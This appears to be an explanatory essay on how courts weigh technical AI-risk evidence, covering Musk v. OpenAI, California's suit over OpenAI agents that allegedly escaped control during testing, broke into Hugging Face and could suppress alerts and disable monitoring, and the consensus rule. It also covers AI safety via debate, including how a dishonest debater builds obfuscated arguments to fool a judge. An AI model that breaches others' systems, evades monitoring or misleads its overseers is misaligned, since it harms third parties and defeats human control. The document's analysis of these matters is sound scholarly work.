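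OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony under the Daubert test, and its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman's signature makes it harder to dismiss the worry as a fringe view, but does not support any particular estimate of the risk.

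The two sides argued over the estimates at a hearing in March 2026. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3% a year for ten years, which compounds to between 10% and 26% for the decade. The lawyer said the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families. Musk's side answered that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates to show that a risk existed.

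That answer helped OpenAI, because if the probabilities were not Russell's own, he would only be passing on what others had said, which Gonzalez Rogers ruled an expert may not do. She also thought that unsupported probabilities would prejudice the jury far more than inform it, so she excluded the fourth opinion. She admitted the other three, rejecting OpenAI's argument that they were irrelevant because Russell had not examined the company's safety practices. For the opinion on incentives, she relied on Russell's long experience and on evidence of massive private investment in AI.

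The dispute resumed on 30 April, after the trial had begun. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned catastrophic risk, and argued that the judge had prohibited only numerical estimates. According to Piedmont Exedra, she then barred Russell from discussing catastrophe or extinction at all, this time on the grounds that the trial concerned a charitable trust and not the safety of AI.

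The March ruling was mainly about reliability and the April ruling about relevance. A party can sometimes fix unreliable evidence. Russell, for example, could have made an estimate and defended the method behind it. More research could not have made the evidence relevant, because the judge was not assessing the quality of the science. Her April ruling therefore does not support the claim that a court found extinction risk too speculative to consider. Fortune (2026) reported that she told the lawyers a federal court might one day hold a trial on AI safety.

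Whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust did not depend on how dangerous AI is, just as a charity set up to clean a river breaches its trust by diverting the money, however polluted the river is. Molo still had an argument for relevance, since the size of the danger might show why the founders wanted a nonprofit. But evidence of the danger might have frightened jurors into punishing OpenAI for the dangers of AI in general. Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk was building his own company, xAI, in the same field.

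She was just as wary of letting the jury rely on other people's conclusions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to OpenAI's restructuring, and a prominent law firm had investigated Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The judge let witnesses say that OpenAI had negotiated with the officials and consulted lawyers, but not what either had concluded. Nobody from the attorneys general's offices was due to testify, and she did not want "mini-trials" about how others had reached their views. This kept jurors from giving too much weight to an impressive name, but also from hearing the third-party appraisals on Goldman's list.

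### A skipped review and a late lawsuit

Russell testified on 4 May about dangers that included discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also described a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety", as eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) reports, but he was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies. The jury heard about extinction despite the ban on the subject, because Musk, who owns a competing company, had already told the court that AI "could also kill everyone", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). It did not hear about extinction from Russell, who studies it.

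David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave the clearest example of replacing the safety question. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI, Schizer replied that he did not need to. He was right about that question, because records can show whether a review took place, and a board that tolerates false statements about reviews cannot oversee safety. But his answer does not establish whether the model was dangerous.

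Other witnesses also testified about conduct. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the closure of safety teams, and Natasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. Closing a team is weaker evidence than skipping a required review, because a company might move the same work elsewhere.

The jury decided none of this. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Microsoft's lawyer had shown jurors a post from September 2020 in which Musk wrote that Microsoft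 had essentially "captured" OpenAI. Anyone can compare that date with the cut-offs, but the jury gave no reasons and may have relied on other evidence.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the verdict substantive, saying it showed that Musk had saved up the claims to use against a competitor. The finding that Musk sued late does not establish why he waited or whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk said he would appeal, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

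### California's two claims

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. During a test that July, some of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had separately investigated the incident.

The first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's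 *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The wording of that comparison matters because "unsafe testing" has little social value almost by definition. But OpenAI could reply that developers test models for dangerous abilities to find them before the public does. The court would then have to weigh the value of the testing against the burden of doing it more safely.

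The allegations differ in how much technical judgement they need:

| Allegation | Main evidence in the reports | Technical judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | What OpenAI told the attorney general's office | Little, once the court settles what counts as losing control |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report in October | Little |
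| OpenAI misled the public about its controls | Its public assurances, compared with its actual practice | Some |
| The attack was foreseeable | Earlier warnings and alleged signs of escape | Some |
| The safeguards were inadequate | The test environment and the available alternatives | A great deal |

A court can rely on OpenAI's own reports much as the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's admissions. But the 80 "known incidents", as Bonta calls them, are cases that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

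The allegation about misleading the public is partly technical. Bonta says OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A judge can use work schedules and logs to find out whether anyone was watching, but will find it harder to decide whether the controls were "strict" without knowing what strict controls look like.

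Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. He also notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are weak evidence of foreseeability if they were about criminals using AI, because an agent that attacks on its own is a different danger. Signs that agents had already escaped would be much stronger evidence, if the state can prove that OpenAI had them in time to act.

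OpenAI's statements after the attack show what it had learned by then, not what it knew beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls when safeguards are lacking. OpenAI has also strengthened its safeguards, but California's evidence rules generally prevent a party from using later repairs to prove earlier fault, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

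OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and new safeguards and said the company would keep working with the attorney general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. The case is at the allegation stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

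Even if the state wins on what OpenAI said and knew, the judge will face the technical question again when deciding on a remedy. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A court might count violations differently. The state also wants an order requiring monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). To write or enforce such an order, someone has to decide how much monitoring is enough.

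### How negligence law handles technical precautions

Neither of California's claims is for negligence (the failure to take reasonable care), but the arguments about foreseeable harm and adequate safeguards resemble those in negligence cases. Courts hearing such cases have long had to judge precautions they do not fully understand.

Learned Hand, who had complained in 1901 about juries choosing between experts, later proposed a formula for reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In a common modern form, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

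B < p × H,

where B is the cost of the precaution, p is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, and H is the harm an accident would do. Suppose that better isolation for a test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 2%. It saves $4 million on average, so the company should have paid for it. But if the company's expert says that the chance was only 3% to begin with, the saving falls to $500,000 and the company was right not to pay. The jury is back to choosing between two experts.

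In practice, courts rely heavily on easier questions. They ask whether a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have foreseen this general kind of harm, which a jury can often judge from earlier accidents and internal warnings. But hindsight distorts the answer. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), three-quarters of the participants who judged a flood risk in advance thought it too small to justify a precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought it negligent not to have taken the same precaution.

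Courts also look at industry custom. A firm that omits a precaution looks careless if most competent firms take it, and the omission is easier to excuse if none of them does. The jury in effect relies on the industry's technical judgement, and it can use official standards in a similar way. Breaking a safety law can be enough to establish negligence, but obeying one is usually only evidence of care, so a jury can still find that a company should have done more.

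### When the easier question gives the wrong answer

Custom is a poor guide when a whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap and a judge could easily see what it was for, but a judge would need far more expertise to tell that every leading AI company has isolated its tests badly.

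OpenAI's reply to California could therefore help either side. If every major lab has the same problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than the others, but it would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Russell's opinion about incentives, which did little to help Musk, would be useful to California. If companies are racing towards AGI despite the risks, their shared practices are weak evidence of what reasonable care requires.

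A foreseeability test can also reward a company for monitoring its agents poorly. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times, but one monitors closely and records all 80 incidents while the other notices eight. The second will look ten times safer in court and will have fewer warnings to explain. Courts try to prevent this by considering what a company should have known as well as what it did know. But to decide what better monitoring would have found, a court needs the technical judgement it was trying to avoid. Legal claims over misleading statements similarly discourage developers from making promises about safety, because they can be sued for breaking them.

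Finally, a company can do everything the rules require and still run an unsafe system. The *Titanic* carried more lifeboat places than British rules required, but only enough for about half the people on board. The rules set the same minimum for every ship over 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size. AI models can outgrow a standard much faster than ships did. Schizer's test has the same weakness, since a board fails it by skipping the review of a safe model but may pass it after a careless review of a dangerous one. Proposals to make a successful audit a defence to liability would give companies even more reason to seek a review that finds no problems.

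## The consensus rule: asking what experts believe instead of who is right

Sometimes a court cannot avoid a technical question, such as whether a drug causes a disease or whether a safeguard works. In American courts, the judge screens the experts' methods and the jury then chooses between the experts. Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks neither judges nor juries can do this well. He wants courts to ask what the experts in the field believe instead.

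### What Rule 702 requires of a judge

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party that calls an expert must persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. To assess reliability, judges use a list of questions from the 1993 Supreme Court decision *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*: whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

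The words "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Daniel Capra, the reporter to the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that many judges had been leaving insufficient data and misapplied methods for the jury to weigh, although the rule had required judges to screen for both since 2000. The committee's note says that judges must screen the evidence because jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the method allows. Most judges lack that knowledge too, and Koehler (2019) asks how a trial judge is supposed to know whether an error rate is comfortably low or a laboratory's controls deserve trust.

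These rulings often decide the case. A plaintiff whose only causation expert is excluded usually has no evidence of causation left to put to a jury, and an appeals court will overturn the exclusion only if the trial judge abused their discretion.

Rule 702 applies to human witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a proposed Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if it came from a human expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Standing Committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026.

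### How well judges understand the test

The best-known evidence is *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), a survey of a representative sample of 400 state court judges on what they thought of the Daubert factors and how they would apply each one. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether a test could prove the theory wrong) and only 4% of error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance, the factor for which they report other people's judgement.

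The survey is 25 years old, and a judge who cannot define falsifiability for an interviewer might still recognise a bad study when a lawyer explains what is wrong with it. Experiments have tested more directly whether judges recognise bad studies. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave judges descriptions of a psychological study, some sound and some with a serious flaw, and the judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound ones. Jacqueline Chorn and Kovera (2019) varied the reliability and validity of a psychologist's evidence, which made no difference to judges, lawyers or mock jurors. Neither experiment reproduced a full hearing, in which the other side would have pointed out the flaw. But in other experiments, mock jurors tended to miss subtler problems even after cross-examination, such as a researcher knowing which participants had received the treatment,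 although it did teach them to notice a missing control group.

### Cheng's argument

*The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) starts from the premise that lay people cannot judge expert questions in the time a trial allows. Understanding a field well enough to assess new work in it takes years, and choosing between two experts may take more knowledge than either of them has. Teaching judges some science could even do harm, because they might become confident enough to stop deferring to experts without knowing enough to decide well themselves.

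Cheng's example is *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), in which Judge Richard Posner upheld the exclusion of testimony from a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, who had linked a nicotine patch to a heart attack. Part of the ruling seems defensible, because a careful reader with no medical training can notice that an expert has not dealt with other possible causes. But Posner also gave a medical opinion when he declared that wearing a patch for three days would clearly have no significant long-run effect on coronary artery disease.

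Cheng argues that the expert community is the best available guide to a factual question because it is more likely to be right than a lay person or any single expert. Litigation tends to hide that community's view, as in Gross's example of the hundred psychiatrists.

The third premise is that lay people can find out what a community believes. They do not need to understand a study to learn whether cardiologists accept its conclusion, just as they can learn what neighbours think of someone without knowing whether the neighbours are right. If all three premises hold, courts should ask whether the relevant scientists believe that drug A causes disease X, rather than whether it does. Cheng limits this rule to questions of fact, such as whether people are warming the climate. Citizens still decide whether preventing that warming is worth the cost.

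### How a verdict would work

Cheng's draft Rule 702A would treat a specialised fact as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. If a patient sued a drug company, for example, the experts would tell the jury whether their field believes the drug can cause the disease, instead of giving their own opinions. They would support this with reports from scientific academies, systematic reviews of the research, or maps of which papers cite which. The judge would check that the witnesses know the field but would not rule on whether the studies are sound.

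If the jury finds that the field believes the drug causes the disease, it must accept as fact that the drug does. It then decides everything else, including whether the drug harmed this patient and whether the company behaved carelessly. If no reasonable jury could doubt what the field believes, the judge can settle the point, and an appeals court can turn it into a precedent that lasts until the science changes. Under this rule, a consensus exists when even the dissenters would agree that the position is their field's. It does not have to be unanimous, but a bare majority is not enough.

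American courts had a rule much like this before Daubert, and many states still use it. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a judge admits a scientific technique only if its field generally accepts it. Even when the evidence is admitted, the jury can ignore the expert. If the field is divided, the evidence stays out, so the plaintiff usually loses. Under Cheng's rule, the jury must follow a consensus, but a divided field does not end the case.

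Binding a jury to scientific opinion has a precedent too. In the 1940s, a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was the father of a child even though blood tests had ruled him out, and an appeals court let the verdict stand. The outcry led to a model law, adopted by several states, that required courts to accept the experts' conclusion if they all agreed that the tests excluded the man.

### Who counts as the community

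The sociologist Robert Evans accepts that courts should defer to expert communities but doubts Cheng's third premise. In a reply also called *The Consensus Rule*, Evans (2022) points out that the amount of agreement depends on how one words the claim. Scientists who agree that a chemical and a disease are correlated may disagree about whether one causes the other. Practical problems also rarely belong to one discipline. Fingerprint examiners largely believe their method is reliable, while many academic critics believe nobody has shown that it is. A jury told to follow the experts would first have to decide which group counts as the experts.

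Evans later developed the point with two co-authors in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (Caudill, Collins and Evans, 2024). They expect lawyers to respond to Cheng's rule by hiring experts to dispute what the consensus is. Jurors would then choose between those experts by their manner and credentials, which Cheng considers useless for choosing between experts on the science.

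Cheng answers that asking what experts believe, though sometimes hard, is still easier than asking who is right. This is clearly true when a respected body has published a statement of what its field believes. Without such a statement, the jury needs to know which journals matter and which professors their colleagues no longer take seriously, and outsiders rarely know this.

Caudill and colleagues would therefore have the judge determine before trial whether the field has a consensus, by hearing witnesses on what the field believes and how firmly. The judge would instruct the jury to follow any consensus. Without one, the Daubert test would still apply and at least keep fringe views out. They think judges would improve with practice because judges see many more experts than jurors do. Their main evidence is a study of Finnish judges who had become skilled at handling medical disputes about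 brain injuries. But those judges saw the same kind of case repeatedly, while most American judges hear many kinds, so the evidence for a general skill is weak.

### Giving up scrutiny of the evidence

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who has defended companies in health-related lawsuits, objects to the whole idea of a consensus rule. He argues in Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule* that it would replace evidence with reports of "which way the herd is going". If judges do not understand science, he would prefer specialist courts like those for patents and vaccine injuries.

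One of Schachtman's examples is Avandia, a diabetes drug. In 2007 a prominent analysis of earlier trials linked it to heart attacks, advisers to the US drug regulator recommended stronger warnings, and lawsuits followed. Schachtman says a large trial later cleared the drug. He thinks Cheng's rule would have kept the defendants from attacking the original analysis in court, because the only issue would have been whether a consensus existed.

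The example is weaker than it looks. The later trial's estimate was a 14% increase in the risk of a heart attack, with a margin of error from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. That result undermines a confident claim of harm but does not rule out substantial harm. One disputed analysis and an advisory vote also probably did not amount to a consensus in Cheng's sense. Caudill and colleagues add that a party could still challenge a supposed consensus by showing that it rested on suspect data.

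Schachtman's stronger example comes from Cheng's own article. Cheng, who has a doctorate in statistics, writes that statisticians have concluded a common threshold for "statistical significance" does more harm than good. Schachtman replies that the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, which Cheng cites, did not go that far, and that an association task force endorsed significance testing in 2021. The two sides may not disagree, since someone can support the tests in general and still dislike one rigid threshold. But if an expert can describe his own field's position in a way that colleagues would dispute, jurors will often struggle to identify it correctly.

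### When the consensus is wrong

For years most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid and dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who blamed a bacterium. A court applying Cheng's rule during those years would have sided with the majority, which was wrong. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for their discovery.

Cheng accepts this drawback because most mavericks are mistaken and a jury cannot tell which ones are not. Suppose, hypothetically, that consensus views are right 95% of the time, so a jury that always follows them is too. Another jury tries to pick out the exceptions, and spots 60% of the mistaken views but also rejects 20% of the sound ones. It is right in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 of cases, or 79%. If it still spotted 60% of the mistaken views, it would have to reject fewer than about 3% of the sound ones to do better than the jury that always defers.

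This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable in an ordinary civil case but can lead to bad decisions about safety. Suppose a field believes a system is safe and is 95% likely to be right. Under Cheng's rule, a regulator would treat the system's safety as an established fact and ignore the 5% chance that it is dangerous. If the possible harm is large enough, as in the earlier approval example, that chance is reason to refuse approval. A regulator would do better to ask experts how likely the danger is than whether they believe the system is safe.

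A whole expert community may also have a stake in a mistaken belief. Under Cheng's rule, courts would have kept accepting bitemark and handwriting experts until scientists outside those professions had raised enough doubt to break the consensus. Cheng points out that the Daubert test did little better in practice. He also rejects an exception for communities that look biased or unscientific, because lay judges would have to decide when to use it and would use it too often. He compares this to research on predicting dangerous behaviour, in which simple formulas became less accurate when clinicians could override them.

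### Two questions about AI

Suppose a state sues a developer whose chatbot helped someone make a weapon, and the developer says its safeguards were secure. Experts largely agree that determined users can get round the safeguards on leading AI models. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, concluded in February 2026 that getting round them had become harder but that users could still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had examined.

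A jury under Cheng's rule could therefore treat it as established that such safeguards can fail. It would still have to decide whether this user got past them and whether the developer had done enough. As Evans would predict, experts agree on the modest claim, but the lawsuit depends on a bolder one. The agreed fact may also not last. The institute needed about ten minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. In AI, a precedent could be out of date before another court applies it, whereas Cheng expects precedents to keep up with science because an established consensus tends to change slowly.

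Experts are much more divided about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5%. A different group was asked about the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the gap shows how much the wording matters. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

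The answer also depends on which community is asked. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, reported by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2023, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The superforecasters have better track records than the specialists, who know more about AI, but those records don't cover questions that take decades to resolve.

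In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded Stuart Russell's testimony on catastrophic risk partly because an expert may not simply pass on other people's estimates. Under Cheng's rule, by contrast, an expert's job is to pass on the field's view. But Russell could not have reported a consensus on the probability of catastrophe, and quoting a few industry leaders would not have been enough.

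### When there is no consensus

Where experts are split, Cheng sends the question back to the jury, though he says a court can then hardly do better than toss a coin. He would at least limit the jury to positions that experts hold. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found such a split. One broad group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. A jury would have to pick one of these views, and the consensus rule would give it no better way to do so than it had before.

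When expert opinion doesn't settle a question, a court can fall back on the burden of proof. A plaintiff who has to prove in a civil suit that a catastrophe is likely would fail, but so would a developer who has to prove to a regulator, on the same evidence, that its system is safe. For the most serious AI risks, who bears the burden may therefore matter more than the consensus rule.

Division among experts is also informative. If four in ten researchers think there is at least a 10% chance of disaster, a decision-maker has some reason not to treat the risk as negligible, even though the field has no agreed figure. Cheng's rule makes little use of this information, because decision-makers who follow it consider only whether the expert community believes a claim. The rule also gives a party that would lose if experts agreed a reason to make the field look divided, as tobacco companies did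 for decades by paying for research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

### When the experts work for the companies

In AI, many of the relevant experts work for the likely defendants. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Including company researchers would let the companies help write the consensus that courts apply to them, but excluding those researchers would remove many of the people who know the most advanced models best. Caudill and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in medicine, where drug companies sponsor research and can create a consensus corrupted by conflicts of interest.

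A judge holding a hearing on consensus could ask whether researchers inside and outside the companies agree, and what the insiders stand to gain or lose from their answers. When company researchers admit that users can get past their own safeguards, the admission is credible because it goes against their employers' interests. Their agreement that the safeguards are good enough would deserve much less weight. Warnings of catastrophe are harder to interpret because they invite regulation but also advertise how powerful the product is, and strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more.

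Cheng would leave a captured field to correct itself or wait for outsiders to challenge it. Outsiders were eventually able to challenge bitemark analysis because any scientist could test whether examiners agreed with one another. Such a challenge is much harder in AI because companies control access to their models.

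## Whether a contest favours the side that chooses the hardest question: the theory of debate

When experts are divided, or most of them work for the companies, a court must fall back on hearing two opposing sides. Economists and computer scientists have separately studied when such a contest leads to the right answer even though the judge cannot verify most of what the sides say. Whether it does depends heavily on which side wins if the judge is confused.

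### Why opposing sides can inform a judge

A contest gives each side a reason to look for evidence that the other side would rather leave unexamined. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compare two advocates with a single investigator whom the decision-maker pays to look at both sides. The investigator's findings for the two sides may cancel out, in which case the work doesn't change the decision and earns no reward. An advocate paid for winning has a reason to keep looking.

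A judge can also learn from what a party withholds. Suppose a developer can withhold its model's safety score, which lies between 0 and 100, but cannot fake it. If the regulator treats a missing score as 50, the average, developers who scored higher will publish. The missing scores then lie between 0 and 50, so a regulator who notices this will treat a missing score as about 25, and developers who scored above 25 will publish too. This continues until only the developers with the very worst scores have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling", and it lets a judge treat a withheld score as a sign of a very bad one.

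Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a decision-maker needs to hear from an opposing party. A decision-maker who understands the issues, knows what the first party wants and is suitably sceptical may not need one. If the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough to bring out the relevant information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for expertise and scepticism, because each side wants to reveal what the other would hide.

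This reasoning assumes that the decision-maker can verify evidence once someone produces it, and that producing it takes little effort or expense. It also assumes that someone who wants the evidence disclosed has it. In AI disputes the developer is often the only party that does, so the judge has to decide what the developer's silence means. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, points out that the unravelling argument does not hold if the judge cannot verify what the parties know. A party may be silent because it has no evidence, rather than because it is hiding some.

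A judge can still learn from both sides' silence. Suppose a test would settle whether a model is dangerous, and the judge starts at even odds. There is an 80% chance that the developer has run the test and, independently, a 20% chance that a critic has. Each would reveal the result only if it helped their side, and neither reveals anything. If the model is dangerous, the developer would stay silent whether or not it had run the test, and there is an 80% chance that the critic would be silent because it had not run the test. If the model is safe, the critic would stay silent either way, and there is a 20% chance that the developer would be silent. Silence from both is therefore four times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the judge should raise the probability of danger from 50% to 80%. If both sides were equally likely to have run the test, the judge should stay at even odds.

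When neither side produces evidence, that counts against the side more likely to have it. Putting the burden of proof on that side makes this inference a rule. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposing parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof effectively between the parties.

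Lawyers can make a client's silence harder to interpret. *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017) found that legal advice has no effect on the outcome if lawyers disclose all favourable evidence. Advice can help a client if the lawyer can credibly recommend withholding some of that evidence, because silence then no longer means that the client had none.

### Debate as a way to narrow a dispute

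Developers often train AI models by having people approve or reject their answers, but this fails when people cannot tell whether an answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest instead. Two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true, useful information, and training rewards the winner. The judge is weak, meaning they cannot reliably find the right answer alone. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

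The judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes between 1 and 100, when there are 25. The debater has to split the total, and says that 15 are in the lower half and 11 in the upper half. The opponent replies that the figure for the upper half is wrong. The debater then splits the 11 between 51–75 and 76–100, and the opponent again picks the half with the wrong count. After at most seven rounds they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91. The judge only has to check the additions and see that 91 is 7 × 13. For primes up to a billion, the same procedure takes about 30 rounds.

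Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computing they need, gives a more general version of this result. A judge who can only check a finished answer can solve problems in a class called NP. With a debate, the same judge can solve problems in a class called PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes working out who wins a long game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. If each debater makes one statement, the first debater wins if there is a statement that, for every possible reply, leads the judge to find in their favour. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes.

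Debate differs from a trial in several ways. A lawyer has to argue the client's side, but debaters can choose their answers, and both can give the same one. A debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest, which allows a short debate to stand in for a huge argument. Debaters can also win by showing that nobody could settle the question in the time available. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward justified admissions of ignorance, but not so much that every debate ends in one.

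Irving and colleagues also had doubts about the judges, who may stick with what they already believe or fail to follow a dispute whose terms they do not understand. Some disputes may also be hard to narrow to a single point, because a strong case can consist of many weak pieces of evidence, none of which settles it. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that opponents can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

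### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting example, the honest debater always knows which half contains the lie. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters often do not. When they had people debate physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

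As a simple example, a computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can argue that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this trick, but they could not find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

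A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw will be. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks any statement A that has an even chance of being true and asserts two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first step is false. If A is true, the second step is false, because F is false. So exactly one step is false, and nobody who is unsure about A can say which. The debater then splits each step the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and one of them is false.

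Now suppose that an argument has 100 steps, that it is either sound or has one false step that neither side can find, and that the judge has time to check three. If there is a false step, the judge finds it 3% of the time. If the judge began by thinking that the argument was as likely to be flawed as sound, three clean checks reduce the probability of a flaw only to

0.97 / (0.97 + 1) ≈ 49.2%.

The judge would have to check 89 steps to get it down to 10%.

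An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical. One debater says the steps are very probably right, the other says at least one is wrong but cannot say which, and every step the judge checks turns out to be right. The honest debater may know from experience that the opponent would have found a real flaw by now, but often cannot prove this to a layperson. Banning long arguments would not solve this, because an honest expert may reach a conclusion quickly using intuitions from years of practice, then need a very long argument to justify it in steps that a layperson can check.

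A long argument is easier to check if its conclusion can be wrong only when many of its steps are false. If at least 25 steps of a 100-step argument must be false for the conclusion to be wrong, checking three steps at random will find a false one in at least 58% of cases where the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can be trusted only when the argument is short enough to search for flaws or can fail only through many errors.

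### Using up the judge's time

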